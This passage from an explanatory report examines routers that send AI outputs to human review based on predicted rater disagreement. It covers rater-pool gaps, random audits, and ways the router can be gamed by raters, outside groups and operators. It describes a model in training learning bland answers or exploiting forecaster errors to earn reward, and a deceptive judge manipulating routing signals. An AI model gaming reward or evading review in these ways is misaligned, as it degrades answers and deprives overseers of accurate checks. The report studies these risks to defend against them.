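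The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges, and on most criteria they agreed with the pooled labels significantly less than a held-out person did.

### Objections from people nobody asked

Labels can't show a split if the people who would object are not among the raters. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population and all its members object to a reply that nobody else minds. A random sample of five raters will include nobody from the group 59 percent of the time. It takes 29 raters to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one member. If the rater pool leaves the group out, no number of ratings will reveal the objection.

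Even a perfect forecast of disagreement might not send a reply to review when everyone in a small group objects to it. A router that ranks items by overall disagreement places such a reply far below one that divides raters over an ordinary difference in taste. To catch such objections, a developer has to forecast each group's ratings separately and flag items on which any group's majority differs from the overall majority. Rater-specific models such as the one in *Jury Learning* can make these forecasts.

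Researchers have built datasets to show such differences. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes one in which large, diverse pools of raters gave more than 2.5 million safety ratings to 1,340 chatbot conversations. To keep recruitment manageable, the dataset uses only a few demographic categories, including gender, age and ethnicity. An objection shared by a group that these categories don't identify, such as disabled people, could still go unnoticed.

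In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The 637 raters in their main analysis judged 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts, with about 32 ratings per image. Average differences between groups were modest. When a Black rater and a White rater judged the same image, the Black rater had a 57 percent chance of giving the higher harm score, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

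When raters were grouped by both race and age, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another 1.39 times as well as they did with everyone else. For Black raters aged 44 and over, the ratio was 1.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. A pool with the right share of Black raters could therefore still miss a view that younger Black raters hold in common, if most of its Black raters were older.

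The 57 percent figure comes from asking raters how harmful they themselves found the image. It fell to 53 percent when Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful other people would find it. Guidelines that tell raters to judge for a typical user may therefore hide a difference that raters' own reactions would reveal.

Quality checks can also remove minority views. Crowdsourcing platforms often estimate a rater's reliability from how well they agree with other raters. *NUTMEG* warns that such methods can mistake careful raters with a different view for poor ones. Its method is designed to tell them apart, but some items may have too few minority raters to distinguish real dissent from random answers.

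### Items that nobody checks again

Once a router is running, only the items it flags get fresh human labels. This is an example of what Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem (*The Selective Labels Problem*, 2017). In their bail example, researchers can find out whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge released that defendant, so they can't directly check predictions about the people who stayed in jail.

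D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When loan officers approved an application that an AI system would have rejected, the repayment record showed who was right, but when they rejected one that the AI would have approved, there was no loan to check. A router's records are one-sided in the same way, because reviewers discover false alarms but never see the contested cases that the router passed.

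In the example with 10,000 items, reviewers found about 570 contested cases among the 1,000 they examined. Without further assumptions, the total could be anywhere from about 570 to 9,570, because the other 9,000 items have no human labels. Studying the reviewed items more closely would not narrow that range.

Retraining on the available labels can make the problem worse. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that scores images and their accompanying text for low quality. It handles items that simpler filters could not settle, passing those with low scores and sending the rest to reviewers. The system doesn't predict disagreement, but its labels have the same gap because Pinterest gets labels for passed items mainly by auditing a sample of them.

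Gao and colleagues used six months of data to test several ways of retraining the model each month. In a stress test on the final month, they measured the share of low-quality items the model would miss if it passed the lowest-scoring half of items. The share was 72 percent for a model retrained on its own past errors and 16 percent for one retrained on a representative random sample. They suggest that the model trained on errors had learned the distortions in the observed labels.

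The approach that did best on average over the months added uncertain and recent items to a representative sample, but limited how far the mix could differ from ordinary traffic. It missed 13.3 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for random samples alone and 21.7 percent without retraining.

### Auditing the items that passed

To find disagreement that the forecast missed, the developer draws an audit sample of items at random, whatever their score, and gives them full human review. Reviewers already see the flagged items, so the new information comes from items the router did not flag. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on the use of AI-generated labels in statistical research, notes that researchers commonly check only flagged records. In its procedure, a person also reads a random sample of the rest.

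Suppose a developer audits 300 random items that the router passed and finds no contested cases. If 1 percent of the passed items were contested, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, so the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true share is below 1 percent. More generally, when an audit of n items finds no contested cases, the upper limit on the share at 95 percent confidence is approximately 3/n.

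If an audit of 300 passed items finds no contested cases, the upper limit on the rate of contested cases is about 1 percent. At that rate, 9,000 passed items would still include 90 hidden contested cases. The limit rises to about 1.6 percent if the audit finds one contested case, and to about 3.5 percent if it finds five. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take an audit of about 3,000 items with no contested cases.

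The calculation also assumes that raters will disagree on every contested item in the audit sample. A single rater can't reveal a split, and a small panel may be unanimous by chance. The table shows how this changes the limit if people split 70–30 on every contested item and none of the 300 audited items shows disagreement.

| Raters per item | Chance of revealing a 70–30 split | Upper limit on the contested share |
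|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | None |
| 2 | 42% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.0% |

Larger panels are also more likely to include a rater's mistake. If each rater mislabels 3 percent of items by accident, at least one of ten raters will dissent on 26 percent of the items that everyone actually agrees on. A developer can require two dissenters before calling an item contested. With ten raters, this rule catches 85 percent of 70–30 splits and wrongly flags about 3 percent of uncontested items, but with five raters it catches only 44 percent of the splits. Even with ten raters, the rule would flag about ten of the 300 items because of accidental dissent, so someone should check flagged items again before counting them as misses.

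The developer also has to apply the inverse weights described earlier, as Gao and colleagues do, because reviewers examine every flagged item but only a fraction of the rest. In the running example, an audit of 300 of the 9,000 passed items would find about 64 contested cases. Each represents 30 passed items, so the estimated total is about 1,920 missed cases. Reviewers found another 570 contested cases, so the estimated miss rate is 77 percent. Without the weights, the developer would count 64 misses out of 634 known contested cases and report a rate of 10 percent.

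An audit must find enough misses to support detailed conclusions. In one scenario in *Who Is the Regression About?*, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses, too few to draw a conclusion with the method. A pilot of 1,500 records was large enough to show where to check further.

Human raters may also perform worse in an audit because most of the items are uncontested. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on a medical data-labeling platform. It found that rarity biases people's labels, and that collecting more labels and combining them in a simple way can fail to correct the bias. Asking people for probabilities instead of yes/no answers improved the combined labels when the target was rare. Asking for probabilities might also help in an audit, although the experiment used cases with a correct answer.

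The overall miss rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high, so the developer should also report, for each group, the share of passed items that most of its members object to. Random panels are a poor way to measure this, because with ten raters per item, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population will be absent from about 60 percent of panels. The developer has to recruit a set number of raters from every group instead.

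Collecting many ratings per item need not be expensive if the items are simple. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50 for about 50 images, or 45 cents per rating. At that price, 30 ratings on each of 300 items would cost about $4,000 before fees. Reviewing long transcripts of AI agents would cost far more.

The developer should also compare groups on each item before averaging, because opposite differences can cancel out across items, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos warn.

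If the audit finds that a group objects to many passed items, the developer needs to know what those items have in common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple model to each rater's past labels. The model uses 483 concepts, such as ammunition, to identify the content that leads that rater to call a text unsafe. On DICES, these models revealed differences between demographic groups that a majority vote would hide. If raters in one group consistently object to a particular kind of content, the developer can search the passed items for it and send the matches to people from that group.

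## Who could game the router, and what limits the damage?

Most of the hidden disagreement described so far is accidental, but some parties would gain if contested outputs looked uncontested, or if uncontested ones looked contested. A model in training may earn more reward for outputs that people are expected to agree on. Raters may earn more by matching one another, outside groups may want a particular ruling, and the company running the pipeline saves money on every review it avoids. No one appears to have directly tested gaming a disagreement router, so the evidence comes from related systems: reward models, paid crowdwork and user-written fact-checks on social networks.

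### A reward that favors bland answers

A developer could use predicted disagreement in training as well as in routing, by subtracting it from the reward:

reward = mean − k × spread

The mean is an answer's predicted average rating, the spread is the predicted standard deviation of raters' scores, and k sets the size of the penalty. A reward model like the one Zhang and colleagues trained would supply the mean and the spread.

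Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. A frank answer explains why the plan will probably fail. Most raters admire the answer but some find it harsh, so its ratings have a mean of 4.0 and a spread of 1.2. A bland answer lists a few advantages and risks. Nearly all raters find it acceptable, so its ratings have a mean of 3.6 and a spread of 0.3.

| k | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the bland answer |
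|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 0.25 | 3.70 | 3.53 |
| 0.44 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 3.30 |

The bland answer earns more reward once k exceeds 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and training then makes such answers more common. This can happen without deceit, even if the model doesn't know that a router exists, because reinforcement learning favors whatever earns more reward. Random audits wouldn't reveal a problem, because people do agree about the bland answers.

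A penalty on variance instead of standard deviation punishes divisive answers more heavily. In the example, the bland answer earns the higher reward once the coefficient exceeds 0.30. Suppose eight in ten raters give another answer a 5 and the rest give it a 1. Its mean score is 4.2 and its variance is 2.56, so with a coefficient of 2 its reward is −0.92, which is less than the reward of 1 for an answer that every rater scored 1.

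A model could also earn reward from the forecaster's mistakes. If k is 1 and the forecaster wrongly predicts a spread of 0.3 for a version of the frank answer, that version's reward rises from 2.8 to 3.7, although people are as divided as before. This would be reward over-optimization, in which training raises a model's score on an imperfect measure while lowering the quality it is meant to measure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which true quality, as estimated by a stronger reward model, improves at first and then declines as training continues. Researchers have observed this with ordinary reward models, so expecting it with a disagreement penalty is an inference.

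### The case for a penalty

Penalizing uncertain rewards is a sensible precaution. If a reward model has little information about a type of answer, a high score may be wrong, and training will reinforce answers that benefit from such errors. A common remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward where their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested a variance penalty and a rule that uses the lowest score in the group. With either rule, picking the highest-scoring of many answers did not lead to over-optimization. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it.

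Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the variance penalty from an explicit assumption. They imagine an adversary who can shift the plausible rewards downward but pays a price for moving them far from the model's estimate. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution, the cautious reward is

μ − σ²/(2β)

where β is the price, which they set equal to the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Hahami and colleagues stress that the formula helps only if σ² tracks the reward model's real ignorance. That is hard to achieve with a few models. With five, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent of its true value.

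In that research, σ² measures differences among models, a sign of epistemic uncertainty, whereas a disagreement penalty uses differences among people. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that ten reward models trained under identical conditions gave noticeably different scores to the same answers, with a typical standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Because the training conditions were the same, this spread can't come from the raters. Lowering the reward where models differ steers training away from answers the models can't score reliably, while doing so where people differ discourages contested answers even if rater disagreement is predicted perfectly. Evidence for the first penalty therefore doesn't automatically support the second.

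Some direct evidence supports penalizing human disagreement. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated several answers to each prompt and compared ways to choose among them. Their most successful rule finds the answers whose risk-adjusted scores are within a small margin of the best, then picks the one with the least spread. Compared with choosing the answer with the highest average, this rule raised people's ratings from 7.56 to 8.08 and reduced their spread from 0.67 to 0.55. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, ratings rose from 7.62 to 8.34.

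Avoiding controversy probably raised the average partly because an answer with widely scattered scores can more easily come first by luck, so its average tends to fall when new people rate it. The higher ratings also suggest that the chosen answers weren't merely evasive, although satisfaction ratings don't measure whether an answer took a clear position.

The margin limits how much quality the rule can give up for agreement. A version based on simple averages would keep the frank answer about the business plan unless the margin was at least 0.4. The rule also only selects from a fixed set of answers, so it does not train the model to lower predicted disagreement. A developer who wants some caution could use the rule to select answers and keep the routing score out of the training reward.

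Even then, the router can affect training indirectly. Suppose an LLM judge gives an answer a 4 but human reviewers would give it a 3. If flagged answers get the human score and the rest get the judge's, the model earns a higher reward when the router doesn't flag that answer. The developer can avoid this by using the judge's score for every answer in a training round, then using the human ratings to correct the judge before the next round. Some bad answers will be over-rewarded for a round, but avoiding review won't raise any answer's reward. This risk is inferred from how such a pipeline would work.

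### Raters who earn more by agreeing

Raters may hide their disagreement if they expect to be paid for matching other raters. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) describes two versions of this scheme, called output agreement. One pays a bonus to raters who match a randomly chosen colleague, and the other to those who match the majority of their colleagues.

Suppose a rater thinks the pest-control reply is not a refusal but knows that 60 percent of raters think it is. An honest answer would match a random colleague 40 percent of the time, versus 60 percent for the opposite answer. If the bonus depends on matching the majority of nine colleagues, those chances become 27 and 73 percent. If everyone in the minority switches answers to earn the bonus, a six-to-four split is recorded as ten to zero, and a forecaster trained on those records will learn to predict agreement.

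*Crowd & Prejudice*, a theoretical paper from 2012, proves a more general result about schemes that judge raters only by their agreement with one another. If raters share a prejudice that carries no information about the correct label, all reporting that prejudice is always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only honest one. Adding a small number of items with known answers generally removes that equilibrium. But contested cases often have no known answer, so this solution works better against carelessness than against conformity.

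Experiments confirm that pay can change how varied people's answers are. In *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014), 111 crowdworkers could propose a description of an image, vote for an existing one, or abstain. When proposals paid much more than votes, the workers produced an average of 7.8 descriptions per image. When votes paid much more, they settled on a single description per image. The workers weren't rating AI outputs, but the result shows that agreement can reflect how workers are paid.

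Workers also try to guess what the client wants. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) documents managers at an Argentine outsourcing company who encouraged this. It also documents instructions that threatened workers with bans or loss of pay. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94 percent of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, concludes that the threat of non-payment leads workers to suppress their own views.

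Paying by volume creates a different problem, because reading closely enough to find an objection takes time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who received time estimates for their tasks said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Some raters may save time by asking a chatbot, which would tend to make their answers more alike. The claim that OpenAI's trainers "cheated with AI" appears in a headline on *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026), a short item about a 404 Media report.

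Researchers have observed the pressure to conform, but its effect on a disagreement forecaster is an inference. The most direct countermeasure is to pay raters for their time rather than for agreement. Developers can check attention with hidden questions that have clear answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested such questions with 90 raters, who each compared nine pairs of answers, including two hidden checks. Raters earned a bonus only if they got both checks right, and those who did were more accurate on the other seven pairs. But if developers include contested items in the checks, they will penalize honest dissent.

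Reviewers should also vote before they see the automatic verdict. Munir and colleagues report that people who check a machine's plausible suggestion are significantly more likely to confirm it than to do the work needed to disagree. Showing reviewers the router's prediction that they will broadly agree could itself make them more likely to agree.

### Coordinated ratings from outside

Outside groups can influence the router if its forecaster learns from public feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot. They might want to make a settled rule look disputed, fill the review queue, or make a contested answer look acceptable.

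A small group can create apparent disagreement much more easily than it can hide real disagreement. Suppose honest users split 95–5 on an answer and a coordinated group supplies 15 percent of the ratings. If the group always votes with the minority, the recorded split becomes about 81–19 and the variance more than triples, from 0.048 to 0.155. If honest users split 60–40 and the same group votes with the majority, the split moves only to 66–34. To move it to 90–10, the group would have to supply three-quarters of the ratings. An answer with only three or four ratings is easier to manipulate in either direction.

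The closest documented case is Community Notes, a system on X in which users write notes to add context to misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Its algorithm models each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's generosity, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion. If both are on the same side, their product is positive, so the algorithm attributes some of the rater's support to shared views. It publishes a note only if i_n reaches 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions. In practice, people who usually disagree must agree that the note is helpful, so a group can block a note by making it look divisive.

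*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Some raters deliberately marked down notes they thought were helpful. X's algorithm tries to remove raters whose votes often conflict with its final decisions, and this worked when there were few bad raters. When bad raters made up about 12 percent of all raters and always behaved badly, they shifted the consensus enough that the filter stopped catching them, and the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

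This was a simulation, and the raters in that test didn't coordinate. When raters did coordinate, groups of 5 to 20 percent of them could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Evidence from real platforms is less dramatic. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites research showing that contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with, and reports that Meta judged its own version too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries.

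X's algorithm partly protects against small bursts of support by, in effect, starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. After nine real ratings, a note needs an average of about 0.80, adjusted for the raters' generosity and views, to reach the 0.40 threshold. After 90 ratings, it needs only 0.44. But this also delays good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness test and found that 34 percent had averages high enough to pass if further ratings were similar.

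Laprevotte's alternative compares a note's ratings with those of notes that X has already published. The new note must have at least as much support as several of those notes and no more opposition, and it must still pass if one more rater opposes it as strongly as possible. In a replay of past ratings, this rule published 75.4 percent of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. People sampled from the population rated the additional notes about as highly as the notes that only X's rule published. The standard version guarantees protection against only one hostile rating, so it wouldn't stop a large campaign.

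A router could similarly check whether one or two extra votes would change where an item goes. Invitation-only panels are a stronger defense for an AI developer, because outsiders can't choose which items to rate. The developer can still collect public feedback to find possible problems, but should train and test the forecaster on votes from recruited raters.

### Operators who want a shorter queue

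The company that runs the router can reduce human review without fooling anyone, by raising the threshold. It has an incentive to, because review costs money and may delay a release, and the usual performance figures may even improve. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.72 found about 570 contested cases in 1,000 reviews. Halving the number of reviews would reduce that to about 315. The share of reviews that find a contested case would rise from 57 to 63 percent, but the number of contested cases left unreviewed would also rise, from about 1,930 to 2,185.

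An operator can also shorten the queue by narrowing the rater pool, because the ratings won't include objections from people left out. They might do this unintentionally, by recruiting from one country or dropping raters who often disagree with the rest.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways to find spammers from their ratings, using two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. Spammers made up 15 and 19 percent of raters. The methods often removed honest raters with unusual opinions instead. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, which can produce high agreement when that answer is popular. In these tests, removing fewer than 5 percent of raters was safest. Beyond that, every method moved the average ratings further from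 those of the honest raters.

These results don't show that operators hide disagreement on purpose, but outsiders often couldn't tell if they did. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine how 1,603 papers reported 2,667 rating tasks. The papers often described how they recruited raters but frequently omitted pay, demographics, training and agreement figures, especially when the ratings were used to evaluate models.

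Operators should publish the threshold, the share of items reviewed, the makeup of the rater pool before and after filtering, and the results of random audits. Someone outside the team that pays for reviews should choose the audit items, because the operator could otherwise reduce the audit along with the review queue.

### How far the technical defenses go

Using separate models for judging and routing makes it less likely that one mistake will both produce a wrong verdict and predict that raters will agree. But separate models can share errors, as the panels of LLM judges did. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared errors. Groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in later training. *Theoretical Limits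 of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But two judges may agree because both are right, so a developer needs human labels to find the errors they share. Separation does not help if the judge supplies the signals the router relies on, and Lail acknowledges having no defense against a deceptive judge that manipulates those signals.

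The forecaster's training should reward only accuracy. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that, under two standard scoring rules, a judge gets its best average score by reporting the true share of people who prefer each answer. One of these rules, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and a person's vote (1 for yes, 0 for no). If 60 percent of raters say yes, a forecast of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24 and a forecast of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.33, so exaggerating agreement worsens the forecaster's score. This protection disappears if the developer also rewards the forecaster for keeping the review queue short.

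A forecaster that was accurate after training can become inaccurate as the model it scores changes, so the developer has to repeat the random audits on the newest model's outputs, with fresh human votes. A growing gap between the predicted spread and the spread in the audits is a warning sign. If predicted spread falls from 1.2 to 0.5 during the model's training but the spread in the audits stays near 1.2, the model is now producing outputs on which the forecaster underestimates disagreement. If both fall, people do disagree less, and the developer should check whether the answers have become less informative.

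Publishing more about the router could help people who want to manipulate it, so a developer might keep the forecaster's weights and upcoming audit items private. But secrecy also keeps independent researchers from finding weaknesses. Truong and colleagues could test X's algorithm because X had released the code, whereas Meta and TikTok gave no access to their algorithms or data.
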